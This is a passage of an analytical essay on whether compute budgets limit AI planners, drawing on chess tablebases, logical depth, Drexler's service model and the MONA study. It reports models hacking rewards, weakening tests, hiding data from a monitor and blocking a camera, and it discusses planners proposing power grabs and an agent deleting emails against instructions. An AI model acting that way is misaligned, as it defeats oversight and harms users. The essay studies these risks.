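A one-hour time limit also doesn't limit the number of machines. A thousand copies of the model could write 360 million tokens in that hour, more than AISI's larger budgets. If each copy writes complete plans, together they produce about 13,500 drafts, which gives almost 14 bits of optimization. If they divide the work, they may do much better, but only on the parts that can be done in parallel. More copies don't by themselves speed up an agent that has to try something, find the mistake and try again.

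In the mathematics runs, GPT-6 Astra's 14 successful attempts cost an average of about $16 per hour of working time, so it would normally reach the $300 limit after about 19 hours, long before the 72-hour limit. The shortest successful attempt took five hours, so a one-hour limit would have stopped all 14, although a model told it had only an hour might have worked differently. At the same rate, the department's $50 would pay for about three such agents for the hour. That is probably too little for original mathematics, but one agent would need less than a minute to propose the board and compare it with nine alternatives.

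## What can a plan contain that was not computed within the budget?

A planner can propose the permanent board in under a minute because it doesn't have to invent the idea. People have long set up courts, central banks and public agencies that elected politicians can't easily control, and a language model trained on history and law has learned from many examples. The department's $50 doesn't cover the work of developing those institutions or training the model.

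Drexler notes that development can take far more computation than a typical service needs. He presents this as an advantage, partly because developers can test a stable product at length before anyone uses it. The extra computation in development also allows *amortized optimization*, which is search that developers carry out in advance, usually in training, so that a system can later use the results with little computation. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the price of a machine over everything the machine produces.

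### Looking up a win 500 moves long

For example, suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player facing one, two or three counters can take them all and win. A pile of four is a loss, because every move leaves the opponent a winning pile. A computer can work upwards like this to fill in a table of wins and losses for every pile up to 400. A player facing 399 counters can then find the right move, which is to take three, by looking up the piles of 398, 397 and 396. That move begins a forced win 100 moves long, and the player finds it without searching beyond those three piles.

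Chess programmers do the same for positions with few pieces left. They start from every checkmate and work backwards, recording in a table who wins each position and how many moves it takes. To choose a move, a program checks each position it could move to and picks the quickest win. Each check takes one or two lookups, as Lichess' *Op1* explains.

According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the seven-piece endgame tables contain a forced mate in 549 moves. The physicist Marc Bourzutschky later found a win in the eight-piece endings without pawns that takes 584 moves, counted to mate or to a simpler won position. No person or program could work out such a win from the position alone in an hour, but a cheap computer with access to the table can play it perfectly.

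The computation was done when the table was built. Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete* reports that one set of seven-piece tables took two machines five months, and one of those machines could run 384 threads at once. A partial set for eight pieces fills 63 tebibytes. It covers only 1.3 percent of legal eight-piece positions but about half of those that come up in real games, so advance computation can be useful long before it is complete.

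Tournament chess limits such wins with a rule that lets a player claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. This turns many of the longest wins into draws. The rule works equally well against a player who has the table, because it limits the number of moves rather than the amount of thinking.

### Strong chess without looking ahead

A table contains only answers that have already been worked out, but neural networks can also store something more general. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, to estimate the value of every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second on each of about 15 billion moves, or roughly 24 years of computing in total. They then trained networks to predict its estimates.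 The resulting player scores each legal move once and picks the best, without exploring any sequence of moves.

Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people and 2299 in a tournament among chess programs. The tournament included engines that combine networks with search, and the researchers also tested those engines' networks without search.

| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
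|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 or 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 or 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, as used to train it | – | 2711 |

The lower figure for AlphaZero and Leela is for a network that proposes moves directly, and the higher one is for a network that evaluates the position after each possible move. On the Elo scale, the 412-point gap between Stockfish and the network trained on its output means the network would score about 8.5 percent of the points in games against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues say they could not close the gap completely.

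The network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, but only 1.33 percent of the starting positions in the puzzle test had appeared in its training data, so memorized positions don't explain the result. During training, the network had learned part of Stockfish's ability and could apply it to new positions. A road-safety planner could likewise propose, for a particular city, a scheme that appears nowhere in its training data.

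Many people called the network a grandmaster because of its 2895 rating. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence is too weak to support that label. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of classical tournaments. The only record they found outside online play was a five-game exhibition. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of Leela's networks, playing without search, won all five games against a player rated above 2100. That is impressive, but grandmasters face much stronger opponents.

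*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes later networks, built for Leela, whose designers aimed for playing strength instead of a faithful copy of another engine. Leela's released network, which Miłosz and colleagues call the strongest of this kind, learned to predict how often a search would examine each move, so in a single step it gives a rough estimate of which moves a search would focus on. They trained it further on games it played against itself without search, which raised its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9 to 94.9 percent. When the original network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71 percent of the time. Even a small budget for checking could therefore help such a system, because it would need to compare only two or three moves.

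The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela as of April 2026. These ratings come from a list for computer programs and aren't comparable with the others here. So capping search weakens a chess program, but the program may still beat nearly every human opponent.

### Paying in training instead

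How much a cap on search weakens a planner depends on how the developers trained its network. The network in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) had a rating of 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Banning search would lower its rating by 1,593 points, roughly the difference between a club player and the best engines of a few years ago. Cutting search to 10,000 per move would lower it by only 137 points.

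*CHSM8* (2026) compares three networks that make one pass per move with ChessLFM, a rival that can search. Searching raised ChessLFM's rating by about 310 points but took about 30 times as long per move. The CHSM8 networks scored 91 to 93 percent against ChessLFM without search and 48 to 60 percent against it with search. Different training thus made up for a thirtyfold difference in thinking time. The comparison doesn't show exactly how much thinking time training can replace, because it doesn't hold everything else about the two systems equal.

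In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured the tradeoff between computation in training and computation during play. He trained many versions of an AlphaZero-style program to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Each tenfold increase in training computation let the program reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play. In 2023 Epoch AI compared several other methods and found that developers could make similar tradeoffs between computation in training and in use, though each method worked only over a limited range.

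If Jones's rate held for planners, a regulator who cut the compute budget to a thousandth would force developers to spend about 355 times as much on training to get equally good plans:

10^(log 1,000 / log 15) ≈ 355

More training can lower the total cost, because developers pay for training once but pay for computation during use at every request. Suppose a planner costs $1 million to train and $50 per request, while a version with ten times the training costs $10 million to train and $3.33 per request. The second version is cheaper overall after about 193,000 requests. A company with enough customers would choose it even without regulation, and a cap of $5 per request would then have no effect on its plans.

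Hex may be an unusually favourable case, because its rules are exact and a program can play unlimited practice games against itself. Developers can't run a ten-year traffic programme millions of times, so they have far less feedback for training a planner. They can more easily train it on what people have written, which includes a great deal about how to win elections, draft laws and protect budgets.

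This affects which parts of a plan a small budget removes. The training data already contains general manoeuvres that have worked in many places, but it lacks the details of this city's 300 junctions, so the planner has to work those out during its hour. A tight budget could therefore spoil the junction designs without weakening the part of the plan that deals with the board.

### Measuring the work behind an object

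In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), the physicist Charles Bennett developed a theory of how much past computation an object contains. He called an object *deep* if its most plausible explanation is a long computation. As far as anyone knows, a chess endgame table is deep, because a short program can produce it from the rules of chess, but only after months of computation. A random string of digits isn't deep. It has no shorter description than itself, so the best explanation is that somebody tossed coins and wrote down the results. A string of a million zeros isn't deep either, because a short program prints it quickly.

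The table for the counter game is shallow, even though people can fill it in by working backwards in the same way. A player loses exactly when the pile is a multiple of four, and a program that uses this rule can print the table almost instantly. An object's depth therefore depends on whether there was a quick way to make it that didn't amount to already having the answer, not on how long someone took to make it.

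The precise definition has to deal with a cheat. Any object has a fast program that just contains a copy of it and prints the copy. Bennett excludes this by asking how far the program itself can be compressed. A program that contains the whole chess table can be replaced by a far shorter one that computes the table, so it has hidden the work instead of avoiding it. For a string *x* and a number of bits *s*, the depth of *x* is

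D_s(x) = the shortest running time of any program that prints *x* and can be compressed by fewer than *s* bits

The number *s* sets how large a coincidence we will accept. A program written by tossing coins has only about a 1 in 2^s chance of containing *s* bits of unexplained structure.

Bennett then proved the *slow growth law*. Suppose a program turns an input into an output in time T. For a planner, the input is the trained network, whose learned numbers are called its *weights*, together with the prompt. The output is the plan. Then

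D_(s+k)(plan) ≤ D_s(weights and prompt) + T + c

where *c* is a small constant and *k* is roughly the length of the software that runs the network. The proof joins two programs together. Take the fastest allowed program that prints the weights and the prompt, and attach the software that turns them into a plan. The combined program prints the plan in about the sum of the two running times, and it is compressible by at most about *k* more bits than the first program was. If the planner also makes random choices, it could beat the bound by luck, but the chance halves with every extra bit of significance.

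In other words, a fast process can't turn shallow inputs into a deep plan. But a compute budget can't guarantee a department a shallow plan, because it limits only T and the inputs may already be deep. The weights may contain the results of months of training, and the training data may contain the results of centuries of human work. Suppose producing the weights took 10²⁶ steps and the hour of planning takes 10¹⁸. If all the work of training counted towards depth, the hour would add one part in 100 million to the total. Halving the budget would lower the ceiling on the plan's depth by one part in 200 million.

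The ceiling might be far above anything a real plan reaches, because much of what went into the weights has nothing to do with roads. Nobody can check, since no program can calculate depth in general. (It would first have to know how far any program can be compressed, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can find this out.)

Depth also has no fixed connection with danger. A sentence of 200 characters takes at most about 1,600 bits to store, and a program that prints it can't be compressed by much more than that. If *s* is well above 1,600, the sentence therefore counts as shallow whatever its content, even if it is "Give control of the streets to a board that no council can dissolve". A limit on depth might exclude an intricate conspiracy, but it would allow any power grab that can be described in 200 characters.

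### Adding up many small budgets

The other input in Bennett's formula is the prompt, and a prompt can contain the results of an earlier call. If a call with budget B writes down what it has found and the next call reads it, the second starts from where the first stopped. After N calls, the computation behind the plan can be as large as

computation in training + N × B

The department might do this without meaning to get round its own limit. If it asks for a revised plan every week for ten years, and each request includes the previous plan, the planner will have worked on the programme for about 520 hours.

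The notes passed between calls can be only a few lines long. If the steps in the earlier plan, which had 50 steps and ten options each, interact in groups of five, finding the best plan takes a million evaluations. At the speed assumed earlier, a one-hour call can make only 720. But 1,389 calls can finish the search if each one passes on the best combinations so far and the place where it stopped. At $50 a call, the search would cost about $69,000 without any call exceeding its budget.

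This problem is easy to hand over because each evaluation is separate, but many problems are not. Ought, a research non-profit, tested a harder case with people in an experiment it called relay programming. A programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and some notes to another programmer, who continued for the next ten. Ought wanted to learn whether many short contributions could add up to work that normally needs one person's long attention.

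A relay loses some time at every handover. If each programmer spends six of the ten minutes understanding what the others have done, only four are left for new work, and a job that would take one person ten hours needs 150 people. If understanding the notes takes the full ten minutes, the relay stops making progress, however many people join it. The useful total is therefore closer to

N × (B − r)

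where *r* is the time needed to take over the work. This is a real reason to keep individual budgets small. It is weaker for language models than for people, because a model can take in forty pages of notes in seconds.

The notes may also leave out what matters. In *Comments on CAIS*, a response to Drexler's report, Richard Ngo doubts that many complex tasks split easily into separate parts. His example is writing that response. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had built from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how separate services would divide the work of understanding a high-level idea, or how the service that understood it would work with the one that wrote the essay.

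If Ngo is right, adding up budgets overstates what a series of small calls can do. A hundred planners with an hour each might produce a worse road-safety strategy than one planner with a hundred hours, because none of them would understand the whole problem. Small budgets would then restrict planning effectively, but they would do so by making the plans worse, and clients would push for larger budgets. Ngo sums up his objection to Drexler similarly, saying that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single unified system.

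He says that a capable system could still consist of modules. But he doubts whether people could specify, or even understand, what each module does and how the modules communicate without falling behind systems that learn these things in training. This suggests that in a relay of planners, the most useful notes might be ones the department can't read.

### A library that remembers

Drexler himself proposes a way to carry work from one task to the next. In his sketch of an AI design service, one part of the system generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. The system describes new designs in general terms, indexes them and stores them in a shared library so that later projects can build on the results.

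Engineers don't reinvent the roundabout for every town, and making their software do so would be wasteful. But reusing earlier results means that the budget for each task no longer limits the work behind the design. If planners in a thousand cities each work for an hour and save what they find, the next planner can start from a thousand hours of results.

The library also changes how a planner finds the board. Suppose only one city in a thousand gets a plan that includes the board, because most planners run out of time before they find the idea. If that city's planner saves the idea with its estimated gain of 15 percentage points, every later planner can find it by sorting the library by estimated gain, even though the search that produced it was done for another city and used another planner's budget.

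A library does have one safety advantage over a network's weights, because people can read it. A reviewer who noticed what the board does could delete the entry so that no later planner would find it. Drexler also points out that computers allow a clean separation between doing a task and learning from it, because their memory is a distinct physical part. The department could let its planner read the library but not add to it, or could erase everything except the plan after each call. Results would then stop accumulating, but the planner would have to repeat a good deal of work, and it would still have what it learned in training.

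### Does efficiency strip out the extra ability?

Drexler claims that cost-conscious developers will leave out abilities a planner doesn't need for its task. If he is right, this also answers the worry about what the weights contain, because a well-optimized planner will have no knowledge of political strategy stored in them.

Experiments with chess networks give this some support. When Miłosz and colleagues trained Leela's network on puzzles alone, it improved at puzzles more than any other version in the study, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 points. When they trained it to win games, with nothing to keep it close to the original network, it got better at finding short checkmates, but its probability of producing the whole solution to a mate in five fell to about 7 percent of what it had been. Narrow training can remove abilities that it doesn't reward, including the ability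 to find longer plans.

But nobody had intended to remove that ability, and the researchers preserved it by adding a penalty for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising. The new version did better than the original on mates of every length from one to five moves. Developers who want a broadly capable planner will probably use similar methods.

A more serious problem for Drexler's reply is that many current services never go through such training. A company that offers a road-safety planner may send the department's request, with some instructions of its own, to a general-purpose model trained by another company. That model uses the same weights to answer questions about poetry, tax law and the history of coups, however few tokens the company pays for.

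Drexler's own account of training costs helps explain why companies work this way. He notes that when many systems share the results of training, the cost per system falls in proportion to their number. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and answers a billion requests, while a specialized traffic planner costs $1 million and answers a thousand. Training then adds $1 to the cost of each request to the general model and $1,000 to each request to the planner. The general model could use ten times as much computation per request and still be far cheaper. Ngo similarly argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of their tasks, so if many services need similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to put them into one system.

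Developers also make smaller, cheaper copies of large models. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a much smaller network trained to imitate the main one. At 100,000 searches per move, its rating was 2,873, compared with 3,251 for the original. A company with enough road-safety customers might pay for such a small planner, and efficiency would work more as Drexler expects. But the copy learns from the large model's answers, so if developers train it on 10,000 traffic plans and the highest-scoring ones include the board, it will learn to propose the board too.

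## What if the bounded task is to write a long-term plan?

Someone can judge a translation as soon as the service stops. The traffic planner also stops after an hour, but nobody will know for another ten years whether its plan worked. A small planner that learns from the highest-scoring traffic plans will learn whatever earned them their scores.

Drexler counts bounded planning tasks as ordinary services, even when the problem is long-term, and regards strategy as a relatively safe thing to ask of AI systems. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, whoever waits for a human decision loses, so competition pushes people to hand over control. Strategic decisions allow more time and have higher stakes, so senior decision-makers have good reason to read the advice and make the decision themselves.

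The department can spend months reviewing the forty pages before it pours any concrete. But the planner has already chosen those pages over other drafts, and their contents depend on how it scored the drafts.

### Three ways to choose a draft

Suppose the planner writes 13 complete drafts in its hour, as in the earlier estimate, and has to submit one. It could choose by measured results, meaning the deaths on the city's roads over the next ten years. It could choose by predicted results, using a model that forecasts what each draft would achieve. Or it could rely on road-safety experts, or a model that imitates them, to judge how good each draft looks.

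Measured results arrive ten years too late to help choose among the 13 drafts, and the city can carry out only one of them. Developers could still use such results in training. They might collect old plans from hundreds of cities, along with the number of deaths in the years that followed, and teach the system to favour steps that came before large falls in deaths.

The three methods can give different results even with the same budget and drafts. Suppose one draft is the ordinary plan, another adds the permanent road-safety board, and a third adds a rule that only deaths at the roadside count as road deaths, so the figures exclude people who die later in hospital.

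| Draft | Chance that deaths halve | Chance that the official figure halves |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 70% | 70% |
| With the board | 85% | 85% |
| With the new counting rule | 70% | 95% |

The counting rule scores better on measured results, because people measure the official figure. It would also score better under a forecasting model trained on official figures, but the board would score better under a model that somehow predicted the true number of deaths.

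The experts would give the counting rule no credit, since none of them could explain how it would save a life. A step raises a draft's score only if they can see how it helps. This test excludes schemes that nobody understands, including good ones. It doesn't exclude the board, because any expert can see how it protects the programme. Whether the board wins depends on whether the experts mind what it does to later councils. Experts can also be wrong about what works, and a planner that learns from their opinions may learn to flatter them.

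### How far ahead the score looks

With any of these methods, somebody also has to choose the scoring horizon. Suppose the junction programme saves 40 lives a year for as long as it runs, and the council has the 1.9 percent chance of cancelling it each year that the earlier example assumed. The board removes that risk, but setting it up takes staff away from the junctions and costs 20 lives in the first year. Over a horizon of H years, the board changes the expected number of lives saved by

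40 × (H − 0.981 − 0.981² − … − 0.981^H) − 20

| Scoring horizon | Lives saved by preventing cancellation | Net effect of the board |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.8 | −19.2 |
| 5 years | 11.1 | −8.9 |
| 10 years | 39.5 | +19.5 |
| 40 years | 494 | +474 |

The board becomes worthwhile at a horizon of about seven years. Over short horizons, its benefit grows roughly with the square of the horizon, because each extra year adds another chance of cancellation and prolongs the loss from any earlier cancellation.

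The compute budget affects how reliably the planner finds the highest-scoring draft, but it doesn't change these figures. Suppose the board appears in one draft in ten, and the drafts are otherwise equally good. A planner that writes a single draft includes the board 10 percent of the time, whatever the horizon. With 13 drafts and a ten-year horizon, it submits the board about 75 percent of the time. With 13 drafts and a five-year horizon, it almost never does, because all 13 drafts would have to include the board.

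The department can't simply choose five years, though, because the score would then ignore everyone who dies in years six to ten.

Cohen and colleagues also attribute the danger to long horizons, but they write about agents. They are particularly worried about *reinforcement learning*, a training method that gives a system numerical rewards and strengthens the behaviour that earned them. Suppose an advanced agent aims to maximize its reward and is much better than people at long-term planning. If people may at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to take control of it away from them when it gets the chance. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests would uncover such tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent.

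The traffic planner will have stopped running by the time anyone could withhold a reward from it, so the argument doesn't apply directly to its own conduct. But if developers trained it on the results of ten-year programmes, the training would favour steps that keep programmes going despite opposition, and those steps would appear in its plans. Testing three successive versions by their results would also take thirty years.

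### Does a good plan have to steer?

Yudkowsky thinks the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score. He explained his view in a written dialogue with Ngo in 2021, which Shah summarized in his digest of AI safety research, Alignment Newsletter (2022). On Shah's account, Yudkowsky expects that AI will eventually either destroy the world or help someone stop careless developers from doing so. In either case, the system must produce plans that remake much of the world, and such plans are "consequentialist", which roughly means that their steps were chosen for the outcome they lead to.

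Yudkowsky argues that because the world is complex, even a simple outcome may require complicated actions that fit the circumstances. If a person finds food in one town and then finds it again in another with different streets and shops, something in that person must be choosing movements according to whether they lead to food. A plan that achieves a hard goal despite elections, recessions and hostile newspapers needs a similar search behind it, whether or not the system that produced the plan will carry it out. He doubts that developers can create this ability for good purposes only. Driving a red car takes almost exactly the same skill as driving a blue one, so in his analogy developers might get a system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they can't expect it to be unable to drive them.

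Soares thinks that being good at long tasks and behaving as if one wants something are more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" to mean only that a system keeps turning back towards a target whatever gets in its way. He also argues that for a sufficiently complicated problem, nobody can write out the whole plan in advance. Suppose each quarter brings one of three developments, and each calls for a different response. Ten years then have 3⁴⁰ possible histories, about 12 billion billion, and forty pages can't contain instructions for them all. A plan that will keep working must either leave some decisions to a person or machine that can respond to events, or send the client back to the planner repeatedly.

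The road-safety board could make those decisions, but so could the transport department, which can meet every quarter and change its mind. Soares's argument is a reason for a long-term plan to appoint someone to steer, but not to put that person beyond the council's control. The reason for doing that is the expected opposition to the plan. With a 1.9 percent annual risk of cancellation, the board adds 15 percentage points to the chance of success. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the ordinary plan would succeed only about 30 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.9¹⁰) and the board would add 55 points. This supports part of Yudkowsky's case, since control is more valuable when many people resist the goal. But he has in mind much harder goals than halving one city's road deaths.

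Ngo agrees that arbitrarily capable systems would be very hard to align with human wishes. But he thinks AI systems may far exceed people at understanding the world well before they become strongly superhuman at seeking power. Evolution shaped people to survive and to compete for control of their tribes, but did very little to make them good at science. Training a machine on scientific questions would reverse that emphasis. Ngo imagines a system trained on experiments lasting hours or days, which analyses them superbly but forgets what it is doing if it runs for a month.

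Yudkowsky accepts a narrow version of this. He thinks a fairly shallow system might become much better than people at proving formal theorems without pursuing anything in the world. But he doesn't think theorems alone would save anyone, and he considers science more dangerous because it requires hypotheses about the real world and plans for experiments. Neither man could name an experiment that would settle how closely the abilities are linked. Yudkowsky said he had found the underlying idea very hard to convey, which makes it hard for others to check.

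Ngo's forgetful scientist is reassuring about an AI agent that has to carry out its own plans, but less so about the traffic planner. An hour is short enough for the planner to remember what it is doing, and the city's staff would keep carrying out the plan for the next ten years.

Another reply to Soares is that a system can be equally good at finding ways to achieve X when asked for X and Y when asked for Y, without wanting either. The client controls its target by changing the request. This seems right about current language models, but the problem then lies in the request, because a client who sincerely asks for the most reliable way to halve road deaths may be asking for a plan that includes the board.

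### A menu of plans

Drexler would change what the client asks for. If a system can make excellent decisions, he argues, it can also suggest excellent sets of options, describe their costs, benefits and risks, and leave the choice to people. The system then doesn't need to combine everything into one score. Drexler would judge the options by *Pareto* criteria, rejecting one only if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

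With these criteria, the department might get the following menu:

| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Can later councils reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plan | 70% | $300 million | Yes |
| Ordinary plan and 60 more junctions | 85% | $360 million | Yes |
| Ordinary plan and the board | 85% | $301 million | No |

All three options remain, because each beats each of the others in some respect. The department can see that an extra $59 million would buy the same chance of success as the board while leaving later councils in charge. This is a considerable improvement, and it only requires adding a table.

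But this depends on someone having thought to include the last column. Without it, the plan with the board would match the extra junctions on success and beat them on cost, so the Pareto rule would delete the plan with the junctions. The department would then have to choose between the board and a 70 percent chance of success, without knowing that a harmless plan could reach 85 percent.

Adding columns makes this less likely but leaves more options on the menu. If 13 drafts vary independently on three criteria, about six survive on average. With 1,000 drafts, about 29 survive, and together they contain more than a thousand pages of road-safety strategy. Someone will want a shortlist, and any rule that produces one will rank the drafts. Drexler says that a decision-maker under time pressure could scan a menu of presumably excellent options and make a quick gut choice. There may be no alternative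 during a missile attack, but someone who chooses a long strategy this way could easily miss a clause about who can dissolve the board.

He acknowledges that a system that offers options can still offer bad ones. Protection against perverse options has to come from how good the options are and how well they are assessed, so he relies on his approval models and on AI systems that look for risks and failure modes in each proposal and report them to users and regulators.

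Drexler makes a similar case about medicine. He quotes Soares's example of a superintelligent system that is supposed to cure cancer but might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. He replies that nobody needs to assign such a task to a single system. Many systems would run experiments, model cells and compare research proposals, while regulators, review boards and legislatures supervised them. Ngo's doubt that complex work divides so neatly applies here too, but with the work divided, many people would have a chance to stop a plan to kidnap patients. The board, by contrast, breaks no law, and the present council, which would have to approve it, wants the programme to succeed.

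A recent reply to Drexler questions the whole strategy of relying on control. It argues that people can control systems narrow enough for them to predict the results with confidence, but that using those systems to control ever more capable ones becomes unstable. It concludes that the most capable systems must eventually have goals that are good in themselves. The reply doesn't establish when the instability would begin, and it acknowledges that it may misunderstand Drexler.

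His argument about the people in charge is better. He says an organization made up of people and software has its own preferences, which may differ from what is good for people. A department that will lose its funding if it misses the target might read an entirely honest menu and pick the board to save $59 million.

### Training on what an overseer can foresee

One suggestion in the debate over Soares's argument was to train a system for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work on how useful it looked for the final goal. The project's actual results would not affect the rating. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system is trained to optimize only one step ahead, while an overseer rates each step with the longer term in mind.

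In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every later reward that it helps to bring about. A system can therefore learn *multi-step reward hacking*, in which several steps that wouldn't be enough separately combine to earn a high reward for something its designers didn't want. Under MONA, each action gets credit only for

immediate reward + the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later

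Farquhar and colleagues prove, for a simple causal model, that an agent with this objective has no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the overseer's opinion of its present action.

The researchers tried MONA in three settings. In two of them, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash performed two-step tasks. One was a programming task in which the model wrote ten tests and then a program to pass them. It earned one reward for correct tests and another for passing them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that a bad program could easily pass. With MONA, it got a lower total reward but wrote programs that did better on separate, high-quality tests.

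In the other, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone, which the monitor did not detect. For a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it described the ratio of debt to income as very low. For an otherwise identical English applicant, it warned that hardly any disposable income remained. The MONA model's decisions were about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect them.

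The last setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Agents trained to look many steps ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box and stopped. Farquhar and colleagues could vary the horizon in this setting, and longer horizons made the cheating more likely. When they made the overseer's foresight less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with very poor foresight, they found a horizon at which it did well without cheating.

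The researchers designed all three settings so that the model could cheat and benefit from it. In the programming task, they also told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve. The results show that the method can work, but they don't show how often it would be needed.

In another test relevant to scoring a traffic plan, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with a simulated outcome. A fixed copy of the decision-maker read each rewritten application, and the model earned approval according to how good the resulting decision was. The hidden signals came back, even though the training still looked only one step ahead. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, and not on what happens when someone carries it out. They rank the overseer's own predictions near the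 safe end of the ways to produce approval. Simulated outcomes are less safe, and real outcomes recreate ordinary reinforcement learning. Predictions by a more powerful forecaster fall between the overseer's predictions and real outcomes. Traders in a prediction market on loan decisions, for example, might spot the hidden nationality and bet on a high reward without telling anyone why. A forecaster of official road deaths could reward the new counting rule in the same way.

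*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tests MONA with the perfect overseer replaced by a model that had learned to distinguish intended behaviour from cheating. In the data released with the original study, a small neural network cheated 91.5 percent of the time with ordinary training and never with MONA. Heath's best learned overseer also produced no cheating, but the agent did what its designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under the perfect overseer. Heath attributes this mostly to insufficient training, since that run had 1,536 steps and the original had about a million. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that a learned overseer prevents it, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole is unlikely to manage the harder task of blocking the camera first.

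Even when MONA works, its agents almost by definition earn less reward than ordinary training would achieve, according to Farquhar and colleagues, though they can still surpass people. The paper's example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. The researchers think MONA is probably unnecessary for current systems and recommend better monitoring first.

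A more basic limitation is that MONA does not protect against a single step that is bad in itself. If the traffic planner submits all forty pages at once, the whole ten-year plan is one step. The overseer receives the board, the junctions and the counting rule together, and the only protection is whatever the overseer notices.

The department could make the steps smaller by asking for one year of the plan at a time. Suppose a scheme sets up a harmless advisory board in year one, gives it a budget in year three and removes the council's power over it in year six. Ordinary training on ten-year results could reward setting up the board for the takeover that it makes possible. MONA would reward that step only for the benefits that the overseer foresaw in year one. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than one that could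 do unacceptable damage. A year may be too long by that standard, since a council could take only an afternoon to pass the law that creates a permanent board.

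## How are current AI systems limited, and do they stay within their assignments?

Drexler expects useful tasks to have natural limits, and systems that work on them to stay close to their assigned work. In 2019 there was little practical experience to test this against. By 2026, people were giving AI agents jobs that ran for minutes, hours or days, and several research groups had started counting how often the agents did things nobody had asked for.

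### Limits in software and limits in words

A developer can cap an agent's tokens, running time, number of steps and spending, and software outside the model can enforce these caps. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave, describes one such cap, a maximum number of tokens. The application sets this limit, and the model's output cannot change it.

Limits on scope are mostly given to the model as instructions in ordinary language. The *Model Spec* ranks instructions by who wrote them, so OpenAI's rules override a developer's, which override a user's. One risk it lists is that a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. It tells the assistant to consider which actions depend on guesses about the user's intentions, and to ask questions where appropriate. In a later explanation of the document, OpenAI says it expects an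 agent with incomplete instructions to fill in details itself while carefully controlling side effects.

That is reasonable, since users don't want an assistant that asks about every file. But it leaves the agent to decide part of the scope. In the traffic request, one missing detail is whether the city may set up a board that no later council can dissolve.

Written limits can also get lost. OpenAI says that ChatGPT drops part of the history in a very long conversation, and the user may not know which part. Something similar may have happened to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, in February 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how she asked an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The same set-up had worked for weeks on a smaller test inbox. On her real inbox, the rule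 apparently dropped out of the model's working memory as it read all the mail, and the agent started deleting emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. A token cap can't get lost this way, because it doesn't have to stay in the model's working memory.

### How large a bounded task can be

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates task lengths much as AISI does, but for a 50 percent success rate. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that this *50 percent time horizon* measures human working time, not how long the agent runs. METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11.3 hours under its standard scoring, which is about four times as long. Both estimates are rough, and their ranges just overlap, at 1 hour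 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes for the older model and 5 to 40 hours for the newer one.

AI systems can do much larger jobs if somebody divides up the work. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from one programming language into another. The original had 535,496 lines of code. The translation took 11 days in May 2026 and about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, and the job would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's usual prices, as much as 3,300 of the transport department's one-hour plans.

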